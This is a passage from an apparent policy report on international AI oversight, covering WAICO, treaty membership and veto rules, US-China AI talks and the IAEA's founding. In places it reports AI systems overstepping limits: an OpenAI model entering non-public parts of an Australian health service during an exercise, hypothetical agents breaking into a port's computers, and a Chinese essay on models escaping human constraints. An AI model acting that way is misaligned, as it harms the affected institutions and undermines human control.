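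This conclusion depends partly on where the researchers draw the line. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, is also open to any state, and its recommendation got the highest score for development. Its orientation score is only half a point, the smallest step on the scale, below that of the 2023 initiative. The index also favours the development side, because it adds three principles and subtracts two. A text that stressed all five equally strongly would score +1, the same as UNESCO's. The researchers reply that UNESCO bases its work on human rights. That is a fair distinction, but it makes WAICO's position less distinctive than the index suggests.

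The result on development is more robust because it doesn't depend on the index. None of the eight Western and like-minded institutions got the top score for development, and six got zero. Six of the other seven institutions got the top score. This helps explain why a new organisation might appeal to countries that care most about access.

The researchers acknowledge that other readers might score the texts differently and that they have not yet formally tested whether coders would agree. They also compared an announcement with finished laws and treaties, and founders tend to make broad promises before anyone negotiates the details.

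WAICO's score of one point for formal structure is already out of date. The agreement, now signed, gives it a charter, voting rules, defined members, and a secretariat and budget on paper.

It also allows a first check of the study's predictions that most members would be developing countries, that there would be no political test for joining, and that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a body founded in 2020 around shared democratic values. All three seem to have come true. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are in both organisations, but few if any others are. The predictions weren't very risky, since China had been promoting WAICO to developing countries for a year.

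### Can an organisation look impartial when one state founded and hosts it?

Open membership gives some protection against control by the founder. China has one seat on WAICO's Council and can't pass a decision alone once other states have joined. The Council considers a fair spread of regions when it elects its chairperson. It also isn't unusual for a founder to host an organisation. The United States helped to found the UN, the IMF and the World Bank, and hosts the headquarters of all three.

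A founder may also have reasons to give up control. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, the United States could have built a communications satellite system alone in the 1960s, but it gave up some control to gain the public-relations benefits of an international organisation, Intelsat. An American company managed Intelsat at first, and an international staff later took over. China could make a similar choice if it wants governments other than its partners to trust WAICO.

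The weak point is that the benefits so far come from China, not WAICO. Xi announced the training places himself, before WAICO had a Council that could decide who would get them. A government that depends on those places, or on Chinese loans and equipment, may hesitate to vote against China even though its vote counts equally.

An article from CEIAS, a European think tank on Asia, describes WAICO as part of a Chinese strategy of building parallel institutions, and argues that respecting "cyber sovereignty" means in practice deferring to state control of information. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will be genuinely pluralist or will mostly spread Chinese standards. An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) said one reason for its appeal is that China presents itself as the champion of poorer countries that might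 otherwise miss out on AI.

Governments and publics will therefore probably judge the same organisation differently. In the Pew survey, Indonesians and South Africans trusted China more than the United States, and both countries have signed. In France, where few people trusted China, open membership in a Shanghai-based organisation would change few minds. A director from outside China, money from several large donors, or a Council decision that China had opposed would be better evidence of impartiality, but none of these can exist until WAICO starts work.

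### Breadth against depth

Suppose WAICO did manage to attract almost every country. It could then have trouble agreeing on anything demanding.

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom called an agreement "deep" when it makes states behave very differently from how they would without it. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), they examined the common view that wider membership makes an agreement shallower because the rules have to suit states that want little cooperation.

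Suppose, for example, that five governments are negotiating how many days before release a company must let outside testers use its model. The most they would accept is 60, 45, 30, 10 and 0 days, respectively. If all five must agree, the requirement is zero days and the treaty changes nothing. The first four could agree on 10 days, and the first three on 30.

Majority voting would help, since three of the five could then adopt 30 days. But the two reluctant governments might refuse to join under that rule, or might leave after losing a vote.

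Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that a few willing states can reduce this trade-off by writing strong rules first and admitting others once those states are ready to accept them. In the example, the first three governments adopt 30 days and agree to recognise each other's test results. A company that passes once can sell its model in all three markets. The fourth government's companies want the same access, so it may accept 30 days even though it would never have proposed more than 10. If later changes need everyone's agreement, it can't weaken the rule after joining.

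The EU grew in roughly this way, from six founders in the 1950s to 27 members, with each newcomer accepting the rules already in force. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, became both wider and stricter over time. At first, its members promised to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and China and India stayed out. In 1990 the members agreed to end that use entirely and set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and today every UN member belongs. The treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it, which gave them another reason to join. This suggests that sharing the benefits can help a body widen its membership without weakening its rules as much as it otherwise would.

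If an oversight body starts small, latecomers may resent rules they had no part in writing. European states and a few partners, including the United States, negotiated the Budapest Convention on cybercrime and opened it for signature in 2001. It now has about 80 parties, but India declined to join, partly because it did not help draft the convention. Russia also stayed out and campaigned instead for a UN treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024. Supporters of a small AI body could limit this resentment by inviting outsiders to comment on drafts and promising from the start to review the rules when new members join.

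How much wide membership hinders a body also depends on the body's job. A scientific panel can draw members from everywhere without losing much, because its reports don't oblige anyone to change. The UN AI Panel has members from all five UN regions and still published its first report within five months of their appointment. Wide membership is a much bigger problem for a body that must make companies open their laboratories, because each reluctant government it admits will want an exception.

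### Should a body admit by shared values or admit any state?

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 European states separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Countries that join must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. Any country may become eligible to join if it commits to comply, according to Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed*. Russia and many large countries in Asia and the Middle East were absent at the start. Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, must ratify the convention before it takes effect.

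If a body admits only states that already protect rights in similar ways, its members can agree on more detailed rules and may trust each other with sensitive test results. If a human-rights treaty admitted governments that had no intention of respecting rights, its members' promises would soon look worthless.

But shared values didn't make the agreement uniformly strong. The United States pressed during the negotiations to limit the duties on private companies, and the final text lets each party choose how to deal with those companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, according to Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, but other parties may take different measures. This is a large concession for like-minded states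 to have made, since private companies build nearly all frontier AI.

WAICO sets no values test for members, though its Council must approve each application. This lets in authoritarian governments whose use of AI worries human-rights groups, which some people will count as a fault. It also gives other members a chance to talk to those governments regularly about safety, which a body limited to democracies can't offer. A country can take part in both kinds of arrangement, as Georgia has by signing the European convention and the WAICO agreement.

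An oversight body could instead base membership on what a state agrees to do. The Chemical Weapons Convention is open to dictatorships and democracies alike, but every member has to declare its chemical weapons and admit inspectors. It has 193 members, so strict duties haven't kept most of the world out, although chemical weapons were much less useful to most governments than AI is. An AI body with similar rules would let the health minister's country join without having its political system examined. The company's home government could join on the same terms, and would have to let inspectors see the records of the faulty model.

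## Can a body work without the United States or China?

An AI treaty without the United States and China could have 190 members and still cover very little frontier AI. In 2025, 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States, 15% was in China and only 10% was in the rest of the world, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

The panel took these shares from the dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled from company announcements and other public records. They estimate that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025, though they believe the split between countries is broadly right. The shares also describe where the machines are, not who owns or uses them. A laboratory in Paris can rent a cluster in Texas. American cloud companies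 often build data centres abroad, and most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has newer figures based on customs records. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. According to 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China's total is harder to measure because of smuggling. Epoch's middle estimate is that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025.

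All these figures leave out the countries that make the chips. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists steps in the supply chain where one company has at least 80% of the world market. These include ASML's production of the most advanced chip-printing machines in the Netherlands and TSMC's production of the most advanced chips in Taiwan. So a place with little compute can matter a lot to the countries that have most of it.

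### What an entry-into-force rule would do

Negotiators who want both countries in the treaty can write its entry-into-force rule so that it binds no one until both have ratified. The rule could require ratification by countries that together hold a certain share of the world's compute. On the panel's figures, the United States holds 75%, China 15% and everyone else 10%, so any threshold above 85% would require both.

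| Share of compute required | Can it start without the United States? | Can it start without China? | Can it start without both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10%, up to 25% | Yes, if China joins | Yes, if the United States joins | No |
| Above 25%, up to 85% | No | Yes | No |
| Above 85% | No | No | No |

A threshold of 55% would let the United States block the treaty alone, while China's ratification would make no difference. Only a threshold above 85% would require both countries to ratify. At 86%, the two could also meet the threshold without any other country, so negotiators would probably also require a minimum number of countries to ratify.

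The right percentage also changes quickly. On Epoch's figures, everyone except China holds about 90%, so a treaty with an 86% threshold could start without China. The drafters could fix the shares at a given year's levels in an annex, or simply name the two countries.

Either way, each state whose ratification is required can keep the treaty from taking effect. It can refuse to ratify, or wait until the others have committed and then ask for something in return for ratifying.

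### What vetoes did to two treaties

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries. To take effect, it needed 55 ratifications, including from industrial countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990, according to its text in the United Nations treaty record. The United States had produced 36%, according to *Russia agonizes over Kyoto Protocol*, so the treaty could take effect without it. If an AI treaty applied the same 55% rule to countries' shares of compute, the United States could block it alone, which it could not do with Kyoto.

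After President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, Kyoto's rule gave Russia a veto. The remaining industrial countries had 64% of the emissions, and Russia's share was 17%, according to UN News' *UN's Kyoto treaty against global warming comes into force* (2005). Without Russia, the others had only about 47%, too little for the treaty to take effect.

Russia had little to lose by ratifying. Its industry had shrunk so much since 1990 that its emissions limit required no cuts, and it could hope to sell the unused part of its allowance. It still delayed ratifying until November 2004. By then it had secured a bigger allowance for carbon absorbed by its forests, and European support for its entry into the World Trade Organization. President Putin openly linked ratification to the WTO talks, saying that the EU "has met us halfway in negotiations on the WTO", according to the environmental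 group Bellona. McLean and Stone conclude that Russia used the threat of staying out as leverage, and that repeated bargaining weakened the agreement.

Before ratifying an AI agreement, China could ask for looser export controls on chips, and the United States could ask for an exemption for models its military uses. Delay would also be harmful because AI changes quickly. The Kyoto Protocol took effect more than seven years after governments adopted it. Seven years before December 2026, the best-known language model was GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page-long story.

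The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, but it can take effect only after 44 listed countries, all of which had nuclear reactors at the time, ratify it. India objected that the list pressured it on a decision that was its own to make, and it has never signed. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and China signed but did not ratify. By 2025, ratifications from nine of the 44 were missing, including Russia's, which it had withdrawn in 2023. More than 170 other governments had ratified the treaty, but it still could not take effect.

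However, the treaty's organisation didn't wait for them. A preparatory commission runs about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, and its network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. But the commission has no right to send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect. An AI body waiting for American or Chinese ratification might likewise be able to collect data from outside but have no right to enter a data centre.

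### Why states stay out, and what can bring them in

Vetoes would matter less if every state wanted to join. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked when states would want to. No world government exists to make a country join a treaty or stay in it, so he looked for agreements that would hold on their own because no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

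Suppose ten identical countries each have their own AI companies, and any of them can run a strict safety testing programme at a cost of 5. Because accidents spread across borders, each programme is worth 2 to every country, including the one that runs it. A country that acts alone spends 5 and gets back 2, so none does. If two act together, each gets back 4, a net loss of 1. If three do, each gets back 6, a net gain of 1.

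A treaty among three countries will hold because if one left, the other two would lose money and stop paying, and the one that left would lose its gain of 1. A treaty among four won't hold. Each member gets 8 and pays 5, for a gain of 3, but it would gain 6 by leaving while the other three kept paying. The treaty therefore shrinks back to three members, who gain 1 each while the seven outsiders gain 6 each. If all ten countries took part, each would gain 15.

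Barrett's general result is that a treaty of this kind can keep a large membership only when it adds little to what its members would have done without it. Barrett assumes that governments consider only costs and benefits, so the model leaves out any belief that they ought to cooperate.

The example also assumes that the countries are equal, but real countries have different amounts of compute. When all ten countries run the programme, each gets a total benefit of 20. If that benefit instead depended on the share of the world's compute the programme covered, the countries other than the United States and China would each get only 2 by acting together, at a cost of 5 each. If China joined them, they would each get 5 and break even. If the United States joined instead, they would each get 17.

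Members can try to make staying out worse than joining. Suppose the three members restrict trade in a way that reduces each outsider's payoff by 4, from 6 to 2. An outsider would get 3 by joining, so it joins. Joining remains the better choice however many members there are, so eventually all ten join.

But trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them. If they lower each member's payoff by 2, a treaty among three countries would leave its members worse off than no treaty, so nobody would believe their threat to impose them. With four members, each would still be better off by 1 than without a treaty. An entry-into-force rule can help by letting the treaty start only once it has enough members to carry out the threat.

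The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer could take effect only with 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It took effect on schedule in January 1989. Members then had a year to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members, and limits on exports and on products such as refrigerators were to follow. Non-members were exempt if they could show that they followed the treaty's rules.

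The treaty had two advantages that an AI body might lack. The United States belonged from the start, and chemical companies such as DuPont expected to sell the substitutes. If an AI treaty without the United States barred its members from buying American AI, their hospitals and businesses would have to switch to Chinese models or weaker ones. Giving up Chinese AI would be easier for many countries. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. For the same reason, the threat of losing foreign customers would put less pressure on China.

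### The case for going ahead anyway

Some treaties have done a lot of good without the great powers. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, was frustrated by arms talks in which any state could block progress. He invited governments to return to Ottawa 14 months later to sign a complete ban on antipersonnel landmines, and 122 did. The treaty needed only 40 ratifications, from any countries, and took effect in March 1999.

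The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. The legal trade in these mines almost ended anyway, and members destroyed tens of millions of them. Even the United States hardly used them for decades, so a treaty can apparently influence a great power that rejects it.

AI is a harder case than landmines. A country that clears its own minefields protects its people whatever other countries do, but a country with no frontier developers removes very little risk by promising not to build dangerous models. The absence of the great powers also eventually weakened the landmine ban. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave, because they feared an attack from Russia, which had never accepted the ban.

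Outsiders gain more influence over AI through their markets than through promises. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and allows fines of up to 3% of the company's worldwide turnover. Most of the big American developers signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, although Meta refused. The health minister's country is too small to bargain like this alone, but twenty such countries could put the same clause in their contracts, requiring the company to hand over its logs after a serious error. The company might well accept that rather than lose twenty customers.

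This influence depends on how much the company wants to sell. In 2024, for example, Meta held some models back from the EU, blaming unclear rules. The influence is weaker still over models that a company uses only internally, such as the unreleased models involved in the Hugging Face breach.

### Could middle powers build a coalition of their own?

In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called on democratic "middle powers" to work together against the breakdown of the world order (Emerson, 2026, *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*). His call was general, but several proposals apply the same idea to AI.

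Most proposals for proceeding without the United States or China are about building AI. *Public AI is the new multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan, 2025) compares the task to the 1970s, when European governments created an aircraft maker that could compete with Boeing. Its example of what is already possible is Apertus, an open-source Swiss model for which several AI laboratories and cloud providers pooled their compute. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* is more ambitious, calling on "bridge powers" to combine their resources, including more than €20 billion of planned computing capacity in the EU, while frontier training is still within their reach. It also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China, though that figure includes people who have moved to American companies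 and may not want to come back.

Money is the main obstacle. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* expects five American technology companies to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, and says no coalition of middle powers could come close to matching that. Other proposals have more modest aims. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) argues for small groups of countries that trust each other and have complementary strengths, because full independence is out of reach. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for national strategies that give a country more influence over the AI it uses. Companies are moving in the same direction. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) treats a deal between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha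 as part of the trend.

A shared model could help a coalition oversee AI developers, though it would not be a form of oversight itself. The coalition's engineers would know how developers work, and its members could more credibly refuse a foreign product if they had a decent substitute. But the coalition would then compete with the companies it wanted to inspect, and those companies could reasonably ask for inspectors who had not helped build the rival model.

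Coalitions can also form around a single problem, as France, Spain and UNICEF did over child safety at a recent dialogue, according to Stokel-Walker. In the same article, Oweke doubts that the UN can do much more than host frank discussions. A larger role would depend on persuading the US government, and through it America's allies, which Oweke calls "an extremely uphill task". Many of the middle powers are American allies and depend on American chips and cloud services, so a coalition that angered Washington might lose its members one at a time.

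### Which jobs can start without them?

A scientific panel can work without either government. The United States voted against the appointments to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but two American scientists serve on it, as do two from China. The second International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, came out in February 2026 with support from China and the EU but not from the United States. Without a government's support, a panel loses evidence that isn't public. The UN panel notes that even government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. A hostile government could make this worse by discouraging its companies from sharing anything.

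Standards can also go ahead without the United States or China if enough buyers adopt them. European countries developed the GSM standard for mobile phones in the 1980s, and it spread to most of the world although many American networks used a different system. Engineers from the leading developers could sit on an AI standards committee even if their governments didn't take part. If the EU and a few other large markets required the resulting standard, American and Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to follow it. A requirement to test medical models in the local language could spread this way, but a limit on model capability probably couldn't, because buyers usually want the more capable product.

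What a body could test depends more on whether a model is open or closed than on which government has joined. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to download, and the best of these models are Chinese. A body without China could test them on its own computers as long as Chinese companies kept publishing them. Most of the leading American models are closed. Testers could buy access after release like any other customer, which would have been enough to find the confusion of units in the clinics. Testing a model before release, or examining its inner workings, would still require the company's consent and probably the US government's. For frontier AI, the absence of the United States would therefore limit testing much more than the absence of China.

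Incident reporting can start wherever people use the models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the EU's rules will require providers of high-risk systems sold there to report serious incidents, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already keep independent incident databases. Clinics using a model could therefore compare its errors even if the home government of the company that made it took no part, but the company's logs and information about any accidents inside its laboratories would probably remain unavailable.

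Verification is the job that most needs the United States and China, though others can do some of it without them. Because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, customs records are a good source of evidence about where compute goes. Epoch AI noticed that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such records would help a body estimate how much compute a country had, but they don't show whether a chip is training a forbidden model or being used for something permitted.

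To find that out, inspectors need to enter the data centre, which requires the consent of the government in charge. How many governments must agree depends on the promise. If an American company promised to withdraw the faulty clinic model, inspectors could check its main records with American consent alone, and China's absence would hardly matter. If the company served the model from data centres abroad, inspectors might need the consent of other governments too.

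A limit on training frontier models would need both the United States and China to take part, because neither is likely to restrain its own companies while the other's companies keep training. If only the remaining countries accepted the limit and let inspectors in, the inspections would cover about a tenth of the computing power in the largest known clusters, according to the panel's figures.

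## What have the United States and China accepted so far, and what might bring both in?

The United States and China have both signed declarations and sent delegates to UN meetings, and since May 2026 they have been talking to each other about the risks of AI. Neither has agreed to let an international body inspect a frontier AI developer. Their stated reasons for taking these steps but not others suggest what each might accept next.

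### What the United States has accepted and refused

American policy has changed a lot in three years. In November 2023 the United States joined China and 26 other countries in the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The following March it sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, with China among the co-sponsors. But in February 2025, under President Trump, it refused to sign the Paris AI summit's statement, which China signed.

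The Assembly created the UN AI Panel without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on the panel's members and lost 117 to two. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. Lauren Lovelace, who spoke for the US mission, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

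This complaint seems to reflect a fear of what the panel might become, since the panel can't make rules or even recommend them. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, rejected new global governance structures for AI at the UN Security Council in September 2026. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that after that month's summit with China, he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20, the group of large economies that it chairs this year, not to govern AI.

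The other stated reason is competition. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) says that international bodies have promoted burdensome regulation and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for surveillance. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

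But the US government hasn't rejected all international work on AI. It belongs to the network of national AI institutes and sent a working-level official to the Global Dialogue in Geneva. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". The United States apparently accepts international technical work when it can shape that work and nobody can turn the results into orders for American companies. An inspection body would fail the second condition, unless the United States had agreed to each order in advance.

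### What China supports, and what that costs it

China's position has been steadier. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 supports discussing an international institution for AI within the UN, and states that every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its social system. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development. This objection applies fairly directly to American chip controls and to groups such as the network of institutes, which doesn't include China.

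China's official reason for cooperating is responsibility. When the two governments agreed in May 2026 to start talks, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the two leading AI powers needed to work together for the good of the international community, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China also has an interest in working through the UN, because developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly and many of them share China's dislike of technology controls. WAICO gives China a second forum, where the United States has no seat.

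Supporting the UN has required little of China so far. The UN AI Panel cannot enter a Chinese laboratory, and military AI is outside its remit. China may praise the UN as the main channel and still refuse a UN inspector, and it has made no public offer to admit one. The difference between the two governments is therefore smaller than the 117 to two vote suggests. The vote shows that China will support a body that studies AI and the United States won't, but neither has had to vote on a body with power over its own companies.

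Chinese officials appear to take the more extreme risks seriously. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

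An essay in a party journal is a weaker signal than a law or a negotiating offer. But the party's Central Committee oversees *Qiushi*, so officials who want to discuss loss of control with Americans can now do so with less risk to their careers. The essay also weakens a familiar American argument against restraint, that China would never slow down because its leaders don't believe in the danger.

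### The agreement of September 2026

The two governments first held formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks stopped for two years, according to the newsletter aisafetychina, until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to resume them.

The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, pressed in the pre-summit talks for a way for the two governments to warn each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The leaders announced the result at the end of Xi's state visit on 25 September. Each government published its own version,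 and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both.

| | White House version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

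"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese version kept "AI". The difference is probably a matter of taste. However, researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, and a Chinese official who read the American text in that sense could conclude that the channel didn't cover an accident with today's models.

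The two governments also describe the subject of the talks differently. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list these topics. Foreign minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to use the dialogue to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). These aims are compatible, but discussing criminal misuse of AI requires different experts than discussing models that escape control.

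At the summit, the two countries also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, although an AI accident could easily become a military matter.

### What the incident channel still lacks

Suppose an American company is testing AI agents and they break into a Chinese port's computers. Engineers in China see an attack coming from American servers. Officials in Washington know, or could find out, that it was an accident. The channel is meant for sending a quick message that might prevent retaliation.

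For such a warning to work, the company must first tell its own government about the accident. Officials must then decide whether it is serious enough to report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that neither government has said which incidents would qualify or what a notification would contain. Somebody in Beijing has to answer and pass the message to people with the authority to act on it. Finally, those people have to believe that it was an accident, which a government would also claim after a deliberate attack.

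The third step has failed before. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. China said afterwards that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. A telephone line can't solve this unless both sides have promised to answer it, even when they are angry.

IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* sets out how such a channel could work. The two governments would agree on definitions of risks and incidents, share information routinely, settle how to notify each other, and review each incident together afterwards. The routine sharing may matter most, because officials who have exchanged ordinary messages for a year are more likely to believe an alarming one. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify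 each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. The AI channel still lacks a comparable threshold for when one side must notify the other.

A two-country channel also leaves out every other country. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The September agreement would not have obliged anyone to tell Australia, or to tell the health minister whose country's clinics used the faulty model.

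### Did the November round take place?

As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate round of the AI dialogue. Their leaders discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Bessent had said that this meeting would advance the dialogue, and both governments could count the meeting as the promised exchange.

The summit between Trump and Xi produced two statements of principle. Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the next day that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump,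 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

If China confirms it, the military understanding would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, "involved" could mean that an officer chooses every target or that one approves a list of a thousand. Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's foreign ministry said Xi had called for coordination to keep AI under human control but described no specific mechanism. At the same summit, Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation that could stifle the technology.

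Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its controls on advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new controls and the unfinished tariff deal could test the improved relations. The AI dialogue is especially vulnerable to these tensions because it began inside the trade talks, and the trade truce runs out in January 2027. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

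Since 2024, the two governments have accepted talks, a warning system they haven't finished designing, and a principle about military AI with no way to check compliance. This is more than seemed likely during the two-year gap, but still far short of shared oversight.

### How the Soviet Union came to join the atomic agency

People who hope for more than this often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the United States and the Soviet Union helped found at the height of the Cold War. An earlier attempt had failed. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. By the end of 1953 both countries had tested thermonuclear devices, and neither would have accepted the 1946 plan.

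On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower made a much smaller proposal to the UN General Assembly. The nuclear powers would each give some uranium and other nuclear material to a new agency, which would supply it to other countries for power, farming and medicine. Eisenhower said this could start without the irritations of a worldwide inspection system.

The Soviet Union first objected that the plan would use only a small part of the world's nuclear material and leave the arms race untouched, and it asked for a promise never to use nuclear weapons. The following spring, foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov objected that power reactors also produce plutonium, so the agency could help more countries make bombs. He was right about the risk. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States.

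The United States decided in September 1954 to go ahead with whichever countries were willing. Eight countries that had nuclear technology or uranium began drafting a statute: the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Australia, Belgium, Portugal and South Africa. In December the General Assembly unanimously endorsed the idea of an agency. The Soviet Union now had to choose between helping to shape the agency and letting its rivals run it. In July 1955 it agreed to negotiate on the American draft and offered 50 kilograms of nuclear material.

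The drafting group then grew to 12 when the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined. Homi Bhabha, who led India's nuclear programme, objected that inspections would fall only on countries that needed the agency's help, and not on those that already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union largely supported him, so the group softened the rules on inspections.

A conference of 81 countries adopted the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency on 23 October 1956, the day the Hungarian uprising against Soviet control began. The United States and the Soviet Union continued to cooperate on the agency after the Soviet invasion that followed. The statute needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada, so neither superpower could block it alone. It took effect in July 1957.

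Both sides benefited while giving up little, and neither had to open its weapons factories to inspectors. The United States gained publicity, customers for its reactors and a way to monitor how those customers used them. The Soviet Union gained recognition as an equal nuclear power, a seat on the agency's governing board and influence among newly independent countries.

This exemption is also the biggest problem for the comparison with AI. The superpowers agreed so easily partly because the inspections would take place in other countries. The most dangerous AI systems are being developed inside the United States and China, so a body with the same exemption would miss most of what it was meant to oversee.

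Other differences make AI harder to oversee. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a container, but somebody can copy a trained model in minutes. Governments owned most nuclear facilities in the 1950s, whereas private companies build frontier AI and have their own reasons to resist inspection. The agency also had years to develop its inspections. It carried out its first in 1962, more than eight years after Eisenhower's speech, and gained a right to check all of a country's nuclear material only under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

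The founding does support a narrower lesson. The Soviet Union joined after others had started without it, while the terms could still change, and it was asked for little at first. An AI body could copy those three conditions even if it couldn't copy the bargain.

### Should the two powers go first?

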